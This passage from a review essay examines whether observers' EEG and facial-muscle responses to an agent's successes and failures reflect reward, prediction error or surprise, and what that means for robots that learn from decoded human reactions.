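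If the observers had learned these odds, each success would have carried 1.7 bits of surprise and each miss only 0.5. A surprise response should then have been larger after successes, but it was not. Pezzetta's thesis, which includes the study, reports that the voltage at the front of the scalp was significantly lower after misses (1.76 microvolts) than after successes (3.54 microvolts; p = 0.016), a difference in the direction of an oERN. Frontal theta, the other signal that Rawls and colleagues recorded, rose by about 7% after misses and fell by about 8% after successes.

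One signal, called alpha, did follow rarity. This rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second usually weakens when something new attracts attention. At the back of the head, it fell by about 24% after the rare successes but only 3% after misses. The same recordings therefore contained both a response that depended on whether the arm had missed and one that fitted how often it missed.

The observers' brains seem more likely to have responded to the misses than to the rare successes. Both frontal voltages were positive, so the successes might have evoked a P3, raising the voltage on those trials and making the misses look negative by comparison. But a P3 should be largest at the back of the head, where the later positive wave was nearly the same after both outcomes (p = 0.62), and a P3 can't explain the theta result.

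The misses may still have been unexpected, because everyone in the experiment had seen people pick up glasses all their lives. Suppose an observer starts as if they had seen 1,000 successful grasps and no failures, and gives every new trial the same weight. After all 100 trials, 70 of them misses, they would have counted 1,030 successes out of 1,100. They would still expect the next grasp to succeed with a probability of 94%, so even the seventieth miss would surprise them. If their past experience counted for only 10 successful grasps, that probability would be 36%, and the seventieth miss would not surprise them.

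The researchers didn't tell people the odds or ask what they expected, so we can't tell which observer their participants resembled. Their summary fits the first one quite well, because it attributes the response to "deviation from the prediction of how learned actions should correctly deploy", which is a violation of an expectation formed through long experience rather than in the last few minutes. The title contrasts error with probability in the experiment, which is not the same as surprise.

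### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

If people bring expectations to an experiment, their brains should keep responding to errors in familiar actions even when errors become common, but stop responding to errors in unfamiliar ones. A few other experiments fit this idea.

*Disentangling the impacts of outcome valence and outcome frequency* (2015), by Wang and colleagues, used the flanker task again. Before each of their own turns, participants saw the answer of a partner who was supposedly in another room. According to Albrecht's review, the partner's errors produced a larger negativity than correct answers when the partner was wrong half of the time, but the difference disappeared when the partner was wrong 80% of the time. Observers have no lifelong experience of watching strangers classify letters, so they could easily learn that this partner was bad at it. But participants responded more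 slowly after the partner's errors at both error rates.

Schiffer and colleagues studied knot-tying, an action that was new to their observers. The observers watched a training session, then more videos in a brain scanner. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex was more active after correct knots if the training had shown incorrect ones, and after incorrect knots if it had shown correct ones. The observers seem to have taken their expectations from the training because they had no strong ones from everyday life.

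At the other extreme, nearly everyone predicts some actions in the same way. Van Elk, Bousardt and colleagues (2012), in *Using Goal- and Grip-Related Information for Understanding the Correctness of Other's Actions*, showed people pairs of objects, such as a teabag and a teapot, and asked which one a person would pick up first. Their answers matched the researchers' choice about 89% of the time. Fourteen other people then watched an actor reach for the right or wrong object equally often. Their P3 was stronger when the actor took the wrong object than when the actor held an object in the wrong way. The P3 is a positive wave, not an oERN, and attention to the task may have contributed because the observers had to answer questions about correctness. But the result suggests that the wrong choice still seemed unusual to observers even though they saw it on half of the trials.

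| Experiment | Action observed | Share of errors | Larger frontal response after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobza and Bellebaum | Choosing a shell | 50% | Unexpected choices, right or wrong |
| Albrecht and Bellebaum, slow trials | Choosing a shell | 50% | Unexpected choices, in empathic observers |
| Pezzetta and colleagues | Grasping a glass | 70% | Misses |
| Wang and colleagues | Classifying letters | 50% | Errors |
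| Wang and colleagues | Classifying letters | 80% | Neither |
| Schiffer and colleagues | Tying a knot | Set by training | Whatever training had not shown |

A response to errors alone can't explain the results for the shell game, the knots or the partner who was wrong 80% of the time, and a response to frequency alone can't explain those for the avatar or the partner who was wrong half of the time. An expectation that combines what observers have just seen with what they already believed could explain every result in the table. Oliveira and colleagues found that participants expected good feedback on their own performance more often than they received it. If observers are equally optimistic about others, they would find errors more surprising than correct actions even at a 50% error rate. But expectation fits the results better partly because it is the more flexible explanation. Only the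 second experiment in the table is known to have compared observers' stated expectations with the size of their brain response, and it found a weak relation in a window that the researchers hadn't planned to use.

The different time windows don't conflict much. Albrecht and Bellebaum timed the response from when the joystick pointed at a shell, and the direction was clear at once. Pezzetta's team timed it from when the arm began to veer, and measured it 300 to 400 milliseconds later, just after the movement had ended. If observers needed 150 milliseconds to see that the arm would miss, the response came 150 to 250 milliseconds after they noticed, which overlaps with the early window in the shell game. Robots usually move gradually too, so the error time in a robot's log may differ from when the observer sees the error.

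### Small mistakes and large ones

A learning program would also benefit from knowing how bad a mistake was. In *Slip or fallacy?* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2023), experienced pianists played six pieces that required large hand jumps, slightly faster than they had practised them, so they hit many wrong notes, some one note away from the right one and some two. The researchers filmed the players' hands, then recorded the EEG of pianists who watched the videos.

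Albrecht's thesis reports that observers' brains responded differently to wrong notes than to right ones, but that the response didn't depend on how far off the wrong notes were. The players' own brain responses did vary with the size of the mistake.

If the observers' response measured how much worse a note was than expected, larger misses should presumably have drawn a larger response. Surprise fits the result more easily if observers predict only that the next note will be right, because any wrong note then violates the prediction equally. If they predict particular keys, surprise should presumably also have produced a larger response to large misses, since these seem to have been uncommon. The researchers had to exclude three players who made fewer than ten of them.

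*Wronger than wrong* (2017) suggests that the result may not hold for every action. The study used an avatar reaching for a glass, and its subtitle describes a "graded mapping" of the avatar's errors in the observer's brain. Observers may find it easier to judge how far a hand is from a glass than how far a finger is from the correct piano key.

Albrecht suggests that players and observers differ because the medial prefrontal cortex signals a need to adapt, and what needs adapting depends on the task. The size of a mistake matters to a pianist, who has to move their hand further if it lands two keys away than if it lands one key away, whereas an observer only has to correct a prediction. Albrecht proposed this after seeing the results, and leaves it to future experiments to vary the two needs separately.

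### Human hands and mechanical pistons

Nearly all of these observers watched people, or at least a human-looking arm. According to one theory, people detect others' errors by simulating the movement in their own motor system. If so, they may be worse at detecting errors by robots, many of which have no fingers and don't move like people.

*Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* (Musco, Sacheli and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 people in an fMRI scanner. Participants took turns with a partner to play single notes. In some blocks they saw a human hand pressing the buttons of a computer mouse, and in others pistons pressed them. The researchers told participants that another participant controlled the hand and a computer controlled the pistons, but the same program ran both. A coloured cue showed which note the partner should play, and the partner played the wrong one on half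 the trials.

Wrong notes produced more activity than right notes in the medial frontal cortex, the insula on both sides and several other frontal and parietal areas. This difference didn't depend significantly on whether the partner had fingers or pistons. Participants also took longer to play their own note after an error, and the delay was about the same for both partners. A Bayesian analysis favoured no difference over a difference by about four to one.

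The brain response to errors differed somewhat between human and non-human partners. When the two notes formed a shared melody, a classifier trained on this response could tell the two kinds of partner apart 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When each player had a separate note, its accuracy was 58%, which was not significantly better than chance. Participants may not have fully treated the human partner as human, because they only half believed the story about the other participant, with a median rating of 54.5 on a scale from 0 to 100.

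Right and wrong notes were equally common, so rarity can't explain the response to errors. Musco and colleagues still attribute it to expectations, arguing that the cue led people to expect the right note. Practice may have encouraged this, since the partner made no mistakes in the 12 practice trials before each run. But during the run, the cue showed which note was correct and didn't predict what the partner would play, because the partner followed it only half of the time. A response to errors as such would explain the data just as well.

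This may not be the same response as the oERN. The activity didn't extend to the anterior cingulate cortex, the oERN's most likely source. The picture of the partner's key press was also the participant's signal to play, so some of the extra activity after errors may come from preparing a slower response.

### Whose goal and whose payoff

The observers in the shell-game study received course credit whatever Daniel did, and the people watching the avatar received €7.50 an hour whether or not it grasped the glass. The avatar observers' brains still distinguished its successes from its failures. People evidently don't need to gain anything themselves to register that someone else's action has gone wrong.

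Musco and colleagues varied the payoff directly. A partner's wrong note lost the participant a point in the shared melodies but not in the separate-note blocks. The brain response to errors did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but responses slowed significantly more after errors that lost a point (about 9%) than after errors that didn't (4%, p = 0.029). The penalty seems to have affected how people acted after an error more than whether they registered it.

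An even clearer test gives the observer a reason to hope for mistakes, as when football supporters watch an opponent take a penalty. If the brain response tracks the observer's payoff, it should reverse between a teammate's error and an opponent's, but if it tracks whether the player succeeded, it should stay the same. De Bruijn and colleagues scanned people who observed a partner's errors in cooperation and in competition. Musco and colleagues report that the errors in that study activated the medial frontal cortex and the insula, and that these activations did not differ between the two settings.

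This suggests that the response follows the goal of the person acting, at least in these brain areas. If so, a decoder that relied on this response could reveal what an agent was trying to do and how often it failed, but not whether the observer wanted the agent to succeed. However, finding no difference in a small fMRI sample is only weak evidence that none exists, and fMRI could easily miss a brief difference.

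The observer's relationship to the other person seems to matter more once the result is known. People show an FRN when they see someone else receive good or bad feedback, but according to Albrecht's review, it is smaller and less consistent than the response to one's own feedback and depends strongly on the social context. Albrecht and Bellebaum cite an experiment by Fukushima and Hiraki in which empathy influenced observers' FRN when they watched other humans, but not when they watched computer programs.

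It is also doubtful that the observer's FRN measures how much better or worse a result was than expected. Kobza and colleagues found that it distinguished between good and bad results only when bad results were rare, so expectations clearly play some part. But Burnside and colleagues found that the FRN followed prediction errors only for people's own results, not for those they observed. Bellebaum and Colosio found that when people learn which of their own actions lead to bad results, the brain response moves from the feedback to the action, but they found no such move in people who learned by watching.

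Vahedi, Bahic and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Reward Processing in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, had the same people learn from feedback on their own choices and from feedback on another person's. They tested 27 healthy volunteers, as well as people with obsessive–compulsive disorder or social anxiety, and used learning models to look for prediction errors in the FRN. In the people with obsessive–compulsive disorder, the FRN differed more between wins and losses when they had made the choices themselves. This result comes from a patient group, which is a poor guide to the average robot user, but it agrees with Sambrook and Goslin's finding that the effect of signed error weakens as people lose control over the outcome.

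Merely feeling in control may change the response. Pezzetta's team regularly asked observers how much control they felt over the virtual arm, although they never had any. People who reported more control had a larger oERN when the arm missed (r = −0.50, p = 0.02). This correlation is uncertain because the study had only 23 people, and the strength of the feeling may have depended on seeing the arm attached to one's own shoulder. Someone watching a robot from across a room would probably feel much less control and might show a weaker response to the same mistake.

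## What facial muscles respond to

A robot can film the people around it far more easily than it can record their brain activity, so in practice a decoder will usually depend on the face. Like a brain response, a facial expression might track the outcome, how it compared with what the person expected, or how surprising it was. Electrodes over the facial muscles give the most precise evidence, but nearly all of these recordings come from people reacting to their own wins and losses, not from people watching an agent.

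### The wheel that people didn't choose

In *Disappointment and regret enhance corrugator reactivity in a gambling task*, Wu and Clark (2014) had 51 people choose 112 times between two wheels of fortune. Each wheel had two of four possible results: winning 70 pence, losing 70 pence, winning £2.10 or losing £2.10. The size of each segment showed its probability, which was 25%, 50% or 75%. People saw the result of their chosen wheel first and, eight seconds later, what they would have won or lost on the other wheel. They then rated how pleased they were.

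Activity in the corrugator, the frowning muscle, rose as the person's own result got worse and when the other wheel turned out to have the better result. Zygomaticus activity tracked neither the person's own result nor how it compared with the other wheel's. Badly placed electrodes probably don't explain this, because the same people's zygomaticus activity increased when they looked at pleasant photographs.

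The response to the other wheel is hard to explain by reward, because people already had their result and that wheel did not change how much they won or lost. The temporal-difference error should also have been zero at that moment, since no money arrived and the odds of later choices stayed the same. The table shows four cases, with amounts in pence, for someone whose chosen wheel offered an even chance of winning or losing 70.

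| Chosen wheel | Other wheel | Reward | Signed error on the chosen wheel | Chosen minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +70 | +210 | +70 | +70 | −140 |
| +70 | −210 | +70 | +70 | +280 |
| −70 | −210 | −70 | −70 | +140 |
| −70 | +210 | −70 | −70 | −280 |

The first two rows have the same reward and the same signed error, but the missed £2.10 in the first row should produce more frowning. Psychologists call comparing what happened with something that didn't happen a counterfactual comparison. Behavioral Scientist's *What Can We Learn from the Solace of ‘At Least’* describes the end of an Olympic cycling race, where the bronze medallist celebrated while the silver medallist buried her head in her hands. The silver medallist had presumably compared her result with gold, and the bronze medallist hers with no medal. Expectations don't explain the difference, since the bronze medallist had the higher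 ranking and had expected to do better.

In Wu and Clark's statistical model, each extra penny on the other wheel raised corrugator activity by about 0.01% of its level before the trial, and each extra penny on the person's own wheel lowered it by about the same amount. The muscle seems to have followed the difference between the two wheels, shown in the last column. If the two effects are exactly equal, someone who loses 70 pence but avoids losing £2.10 should frown less than someone who wins 70 pence but misses £2.10, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this. The effects are also tiny. Going from the largest win to the largest loss raised activity by only about 4%, which a camera might not detect.

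A reaction to missed gains could still be useful to a learning program. If an agent chooses equally often between two actions, V is the average of their Qs, so the advantage of the first is

A<sub>1</sub> = Q<sub>1</sub> − (Q<sub>1</sub> + Q<sub>2</sub>)/2 = (Q<sub>1</sub> − Q<sub>2</sub>)/2.

Averaged over many attempts, the difference between the reward from an action and the reward the other action would have given is therefore twice the advantage. For the robot with a firm and a clumsy grasp, the difference for the firm grasp is +0.6. It stays the same as the robot improves, whereas the advantage of the firm grasp shrinks towards zero. But the observer would have to know what the other grasp would have done, and people watching a robot are rarely shown that.

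Wu and Clark also tested whether the probability of the results affected either muscle, and found no significant effect. This does not support the surprise view. It is weaker evidence against signed error, because the predicted effect is so small. On a wheel that pays either +70 or −210, losing has a signed error of −210 when the chance of losing is 25%, and −70 when it is 75%. At about 0.01% per penny, that difference would change corrugator activity by just over 1%, which the experiment could easily have missed.

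These participants chose the wheel themselves, and regret is usually about one's own choices. Researchers could test whether an agent's missed gains affect an observer the same way by having a program choose the wheel while a person watches. They could also vary whether the observer shares the winnings, to test whether the effect depends on having a stake in the outcome.

### The power to change the result

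People's facial expressions also seem to depend on whether they can change a result. *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task* (Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer, 2015) tested a theory that expressions build up in steps as a person evaluates an event. The person registers first whether it is new, then whether it is pleasant, then whether it helps or hinders their goals, and finally whether they can control the consequences. In two gambling experiments, feedback told people whether they had won, lost or broken even, and gave them information about their power to change the result in their favour. The researchers recorded activity in the corrugator, the cheek and the frontalis, the forehead muscle that raises the brows.

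The result began to affect muscle activity about 600 milliseconds after the feedback, and power began to affect it at about 800 milliseconds. The facial response therefore starts after the FRN has ended, but earlier than the annotated videos of Robotaxi observers suggest. Frowns and nods in those videos most often began about 1.5 seconds after the event, but electrodes can detect a contraction before anyone can see it.

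People's facial muscles responded differently to wins and losses when they had high power, but this difference largely disappeared when they had low power. This pattern is less certain than the timings, because it appeared over the corrugator and cheek in the first experiment but over the frontalis in the second. If it is real, the reactions of people watching a robot would be harder to decode, since they can seldom change what it does. The pattern would also match what Sambrook and Goslin found for brain responses. However, Gentsch's participants were gambling for themselves even when their power was low, so they weren't observers either.

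In the earlier muscle studies that Gentsch and colleagues review, brows rose about 100 milliseconds after a novel event, frowns at unpleasant events began after 400 to 700 milliseconds, and responses to whether an event helped or hindered a goal came after 800 to 1,000 milliseconds. A single reaction may therefore begin with surprise and continue with a judgment of whether the event was good. A decoder that keeps only the highest value of each facial movement over several frames, as Cui and colleagues' did, loses some of the order of these responses.

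Some individual movements are also ambiguous. Most of the earlier studies found more cheek activity after wins than losses, but a few found the reverse. This mixed record fits EMPATHIC's finding that smiles were not associated with either gains or losses. Raised brows are often taken for surprise, but the theory that Gentsch's team tested predicts that people also raise their brows when they lack the power to deal with a problem. Someone watching a robot drive towards a glass door could raise their brows for either reason.

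### Expressions and later learning

Muscle recordings show how a face responds to a result, but not what the person learns from it. Haines, Rass and colleagues (2021) studied both in *Negative Affect Induces Rapid Learning of Counterfactual Representations*. People made risky choices and saw the results while software analysed their faces to estimate how strongly positive or negative their expressions were. The team also fitted learning models to the choices. In such models, people learn about the options they rejected as well as the one they took. If someone rejects an option they think is worthless and then learns it would have paid £10, a learning rate of 0.2 raises their estimate to £2, and a rate of 0.5 raises it to £5.

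People gradually learned to take the results of options they had rejected into account, and they updated their estimates faster when their expressions were more intensely negative. In this model, the expression is linked to the learning rate, which is the same whether the rejected option did better or worse than expected. Unsigned error plays a similar role in the rule that Diederen and Fletcher describe. A program learning from faces might therefore be able to use the strength of a frown to predict how much a person will revise their estimate, but not in which direction.

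The title claims that negative feelings cause the faster learning, but the method cannot show this because the team measured expressions without manipulating them. People may instead have frowned because they were working hard to revise their estimates. They were also reacting to their own choices rather than an agent's.

*Emotion-based reinforcement learning*, another study that modelled people's choices, found that regret influenced those choices more when people expected it than when they didn't. The prevailing theory of regret predicted the opposite. If facial expressions follow the same pattern, people might frown more at a mistake they had long feared than at one they hadn't foreseen. This is only a possibility, because the study concerned choices rather than expressions.

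### A lost coin and no frown

The contrary evidence comes from a more frustrating task. In *Escalating frustration*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 32 people collect the four quarters of a picture of a €2 coin by quickly indicating which way arrows pointed. Sometimes the program gave them the first quarters free. At steps fixed in advance, it told them they had been too slow and took away their chance to get the coin. Afterwards, people reported more frustration and surprise about being blocked when they had been close to completing the coin.

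Activity in the corrugator (p = 0.15) and the zygomaticus (p = 0.84) did not differ significantly between wins and blocked wins. The zygomaticus was slightly more active after wins on average, but only because of a few people.

The experiment repeated a 2014 study of frustration by Yu and colleagues and added muscle recordings, so it isn't a direct replication of Wu and Clark's. Eben and colleagues suspect that their sample was too small, which is plausible because the effects in the wheel experiment were small. They also had too few trials to analyse each stage separately, so they averaged blocks one step from the coin with blocks at the very start, which people found much less frustrating. People who were blocked only missed a possible gain, whereas people in the wheel experiment could lose money.

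The recordings stopped two seconds after the result, which may have been too early to capture some smiles. This explains the corrugator result less well, since Gentsch's team saw differences between wins and losses from about 600 milliseconds. The safest reading is that wins and losses affect the corrugator on average, but too weakly to show in every task or every person. This seriously limits a decoder, which has to interpret one reaction from one face.

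### Surprise without the surprised face

In *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays*, Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues (2006) found that surprised people rarely make the classic surprised face, with raised brows, wide eyes and an open mouth. Engineers therefore can't test the surprise view just by counting these faces. In eight experiments, the researchers got people used to a pattern and then broke it. Most people said they were surprised, and their behaviour agreed, but only 4% to 25% showed any expression of surprise. Most of those only raised their brows, and nobody showed all three parts of the expression. Expressions did not become more common when the researchers made the event more surprising, longer or more complex, or when they changed the social setting.

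Startling events don't reliably produce the facial expression of surprise. *Spontaneous Facial Expressions and Micro-expressions Coding* describes an early experiment by Landis in which a firecracker landed on the back of a person's chair. About 30% of people raised their brows, and about 20% widened their eyes.

If an agent surprises 100 observers, a decoder that detects surprised faces might identify between 4 and 25 of them. This weakens the surprise view as an account of visible expressions, though not of brain responses. The absence of surprised faces in a recording is also weak evidence that the agent surprised no one. When Cui and colleagues' annotators saw no raised brows after a crash, the observer may still have been surprised.

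Surprise could also appear as a frown. In *Corrugator activity confirms immediate negative affect in surprise*, people read trivia statements, some much more surprising than others. The surprising ones increased activity in the corrugator, but not significantly in the frontalis or the zygomaticus. The researchers argue that information contradicting what people know is harder to process, which is briefly unpleasant. They warn that their sample was small and that the unpleasantness may be a by-product of the extra mental effort.

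If surprise makes people frown, an unexpected success could make them frown as much as a mistake does. Wu and Clark's result suggests otherwise, since improbable results on the wheels had no detectable effect on the corrugator. The wheel and trivia tasks may differ in how deeply they violate expectations. People know that a 25% segment will sometimes come up, so they don't have to revise a belief when it does, whereas a startling fact contradicts something they had long assumed. A robot that puts a cup down in mid-air is more like the startling fact. The trivia had no payoff, so its readers were a little more like unpaid observers, but they weren't watching anyone act.

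### An android that smiles when it wins

The social setting affects some expressions more than others. It did not affect surprised expressions in Reisenzein's experiments, but Schuetzwohl and Reisenzein, summarising earlier research, note that the presence of other people seems to prompt smiling as strongly as the smiler's own feelings do. This is a problem for a decoder trained in a laboratory where each observer sat alone.

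A robot with a face can be part of the social setting too. In *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns*, Hofree, Ruvolo and colleagues (2018) had 27 students play 32 dice games with an android that looked like Albert Einstein. The player rolled first and saw their own dice, then the android rolled dice that nobody saw. In some games the android was a teammate, so both won if its roll was higher, and in others it was an opponent. Half the time, a line of text announced the result. The rest of the time, the android smiled if it had won and frowned if it had lost, and players had to work out from its expression whether they had won.

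Players smiled more when they won, whether they learned of the win from a teammate's smile or an opponent's frown. The corrugator relaxed over each trial, but less after losses, and again it made no significant difference which expression signaled the outcome. The corrugator result was weaker, and it wasn't significant in the second half of the trial alone (p = 0.12).

People behaved quite differently in an earlier experiment with the same android, when they had nothing at stake. They watched it and copied its expressions, smiling when it smiled and frowning when it frowned. This copying could cause problems for a decoder trained on people watching an expressive robot. If the robot smiles after every success, observers may smile because the robot did, and the decoder could learn to detect the robot's smile from their faces. It would then fail on a robot that had no face or that smiled at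 its own mistakes.

How players learned the result also made some difference. Corrugator activity differed significantly between losses and wins when the android's face showed the result (p = 0.02), but not when text did (p = 0.38). Hofree and colleagues call this finding preliminary, partly because the android was a player and the screen wasn't, which may have made the face more engaging. If the finding holds, people could frown clearly when a robot's face shows a failure but hardly at all when a status display reports it.

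The dice could also separate reward from expectation. A player who rolls a total of 3 knows that the android will beat it 92% of the time, but a player who rolls 11 knows that this will happen only 3% of the time, when the android rolls a 12. Losing with an 11 is therefore much more surprising than losing with a 3, and has a much larger signed error, even though the result is the same. Hofree's comparisons of wins and losses combine these cases, so they don't show whether the muscles responded to the result or to how it differed from what the player expected. The players also had their own result to react to, even while watching the android's face.

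### Mistakes in conversation

Recordings of people reacting to a robot's mistakes, with no money at stake, come closer to the conditions in which a decoder would work. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) used 240 filmed conversations in which a robot explained recipes to 40 people. The robot's script included four kinds of deliberate mistake: interrupting, giving too much information, giving too little, and making irrelevant comments. After replying to each thing the robot said, people pressed a button to indicate whether it was a mistake or out of place. They flagged 27% of about 2,600 exchanges. This let the researchers train their model on what people noticed, whereas earlier studies had relied on the script or on outside judges.

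The best version of the model achieved an AUC of 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen flagged exchange higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one. The model analysed only the moments when the face moved most, and in a separate check, its method for finding these moments picked out 30 of the 49 that a person had marked. It may therefore have missed some informative expressions.

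People didn't do much better with the complete clips, though. Seventeen raters watched 20 silent exchanges, six of them flagged as containing a mistake, and classified 56% correctly on average. The best rater scored 70%, the same as answering "no mistake" every time. The raters also agreed with each other no more than expected by chance.

To check that the model could recognise an expression at all, the team trained it on short internet clips of people who looked either obviously confused or neutral, and its AUC rose to 0.78. That shows some ability, but the test set had only about 28 clips. The model classified 69.7% of them correctly, and labelling every clip "confused" would have done as well, because about 70% of them showed confusion.

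These results don't favour any of the three views. A flagged mistake was both worse and rarer than an ordinary exchange, so reward, signed error and surprise all predict some difference in people's faces. Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it in a way that others can recognise. Other teams have had more success with robots that do physical tasks, and people visibly reacted to nearly all of the errors in *Signal or 'Noise'*. But a decoder can use a visible reaction only if it looks different from what the same person does when nothing has gone wrong, and people nod, smile and frown all the time in conversation.

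The people in these conversations weren't quite observers either, because the robot was talking to them and waiting for answers. Of the face studies covered so far, only the Robotaxi recordings come from people who just watched an agent succeed and fail at a task, and those were made with cameras, not electrodes. The people who only watched the Einstein android saw it change its expression, but it had no task. Janssens and colleagues suggest that their participants showed so little because they probably expected mistakes, the mistakes had no consequences for them, and the robot never responded to their expressions. The button may also have mattered, since people about to report a mistake by pressing it have less reason to frown.

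## How changed expectations mislead a decoder

If expectations affect reactions, as they may have with the recipe robot, a decoder trained on one group of observers can be wrong about another group with different expectations, even if it measures every reaction perfectly. The kind of error depends on whether the reactions track reward, surprise or prediction error.

Suppose a designer trains a decoder to estimate reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the reactions of observers who always expected 0.5. Let r be the reward, b the reward the observer expects, and x the strength of the reaction, and assume there is no noise. If reactions follow reward alone, x equals r. The decoder learns to output x, and it stays correct whatever later observers expect.

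### Reward minus expectation

If reactions follow the signed error, x = r − b. Every reaction in the training data was therefore r − 0.5, and the decoder learned to add 0.5 back. For an observer with a different expectation, its output is

r − b + 0.5,

which is wrong by 0.5 − b. The table shows what happens with two robots that observers view differently.

| Robot | Expected reward | Actual reward | Reaction | Decoder's output |
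|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.7 |

Robot A earned twice as much reward as robot B, but the decoder scores it lower. The order reverses whenever the better robot's lead in expectations (here 0.7) is larger than its lead in reward (0.4). People probably expect more from a finished product than from a prototype, so a company that compared the two by filming users' reactions could easily pick the wrong one.

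Reactions may depend only partly on expectations, as happiness did in Rutledge's gambling experiments. If observers subtract only half of what they expect, the decoder learns to add back 0.25 and scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.55, which is the right order by a margin of only 0.05.

The decoder still ranks events correctly as long as the observer's expectation stays the same. If an observer always expects 0.9, the decoder outputs 0.4 for a reward of 0.8 and 0.2 for a reward of 0.6. Both outputs are too low by the same 0.4, so the better event still scores higher.

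Training on more varied observers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose half of them expect 0.2 and half expect 0.8. If both groups are right on average and their prediction errors have the same distribution, the reaction doesn't show which group an observer belongs to. The decoder can then do no better than add back the average expectation, which is again 0.5.

### The size of the error without its sign

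Changed expectations mislead the decoder more if reactions follow the unsigned error. Suppose the designer trains the decoder on observers who expect success with probability 0.9. Success then produces a reaction of 0.1 and failure a reaction of 0.9, so the decoder learns that a small reaction means success.

| Expected probability of success | Reaction to success | Reaction to failure | Decoder's output |
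|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Correct |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Same for both |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Reversed |

When observers expect success with a probability of only 0.1, success produces the large reaction that failure produced in training, and the decoder's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. This is worse than giving a program random rewards, which would teach it nothing, because a program rewarded by this decoder would learn to fail. The same happens if reactions track surprise, because the values for success and failure (0.15 and 3.3 bits) also swap.

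A designer who knew about the reversal could correct for it by flipping the decoder's output. In the middle row, though, the reactions are identical, so no decoder could recover the result from them. Testing on held-out recordings of the same observers and agent wouldn't reveal the problem, because the observers would have the same expectations as in training. A designer could easily cause this problem by training a decoder on people watching a competent robot and then using it to teach a beginner.

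### As the agent improves

Expectations can also change while a single agent learns. Suppose the agent's success rate rises and an attentive observer always expects the current rate. The table uses the earlier signed-error decoder, which adds 0.5 to every reaction.

| Success rate and expectation | Reaction to success | Reaction to failure | Output for success | Output for failure | Average output |
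|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.80 | −0.20 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.95 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.5 |

As the agent improves, the observer's reaction to success shrinks almost to nothing, and the decoder's average output stays at 0.5. A designer monitoring that output would see progress only while the observer's expectations lagged behind the agent's performance. But the decoder always scores success exactly 1 higher than failure, so a program that only needs to rank the two outcomes can still learn.

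An unsigned-error decoder trained at an expectation of 0.9 rewards failure until the observer's expectation passes 0.5, so the agent may never become good enough for the decoder to start rewarding success.

Some learning experiments avoid the problem because nobody watches the agent learn. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a decoder on EEG from 12 people who had watched a robot do things they didn't expect. The decoder then stayed fixed while a simulated arm learned to carry a can past obstacles, with a reward that included 1 minus the decoded probability of an error. The arm performed well, but Kim replayed the old EEG recordings during learning, so no observer could come to expect more of the arm as it improved.

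### When the expectation cancels out

Whether a shifting expectation does harm also depends on the learning method. COACH belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods, and like the rest of the family it can tolerate an expectation that is the same for every action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the proof line by line. In the notation used earlier for COACH, the average contribution of an expectation b(s) to the update is

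Σ<sub>a</sub> π(s, a) · b(s) · ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a) = b(s) · ∇Σ<sub>a</sub> π(s, a) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0.

The π(s, a) outside the fraction weights each action by the probability that the agent takes it. It cancels the π(s, a) in the denominator, leaving only the change in the sum of the action probabilities, which is zero because they always sum to 1.

The robot with two grasps shows this in numbers. If one adjustable number θ controls how often it uses the firm grasp, and p is the probability of that grasp, the average update is proportional to

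p(1 − p)[(0.9 − b) − (0.3 − b)] = p(1 − p) × 0.6.

When the robot uses the grasps equally often, this is 0.15 for an observer who expects nothing and for one who expects 0.9.

The observer's expectation does affect the noise. In this example, a single update has a variance of 0.1275 if the observer expects 0, and 0.0375 if the observer expects 0.6, the robot's true average. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows more generally that subtracting a well-chosen baseline can greatly reduce the variance without adding bias. A program of this kind could therefore learn faster from reactions that track reward minus an accurate expectation than from reactions that track reward alone.

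But the expectation must not depend on the action. If observers revise it after seeing the grasp and before the result, they might expect 0.8 from the firm grasp and 0.4 from the clumsy one. Their average reactions are then +0.1 and −0.1, a difference of 0.2 instead of 0.6. If they overrate the firm grasp at 1.0 and underrate the clumsy one at 0.2, the averages are −0.1 and +0.1, and the robot learns to choose the clumsy grasp.

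The argument also fails for unsigned error, because it isn't reward minus a constant. With the reversed decoder from the earlier table, the firm grasp would score 0.1 on average and the clumsy one 0.7.

### Reactions used as reward

Many programs instead treat the decoder's output as reward and add it up over time. An action then affects later expectations as well as rewards, so the proof for policy gradients no longer applies.

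Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. They proved that adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

at every step doesn't change which policies are best. Φ, called the potential, can be any function that gives each situation a number. The full temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the reward plus a term of this form, so a program can use it as reward and still find the best policy.

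The reason is easiest to see without discounting. The agent gains each situation's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole episode, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting point, which is the same for every policy. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, note that the value of any policy in a situation falls by that situation's potential, Φ(s), so policies that were nearly the best remain so.

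The potential doesn't have to be correct, which helps when the observer mistakes a dead end for a shortcut. Suppose this observer expects 0.5 at the junction, 0.9 after a turn into the dead end and 0.3 after a turn the other way. The dead end actually gives a reward of 0, and the other route gives 1.

| Route | Reaction at the turn | Reaction at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
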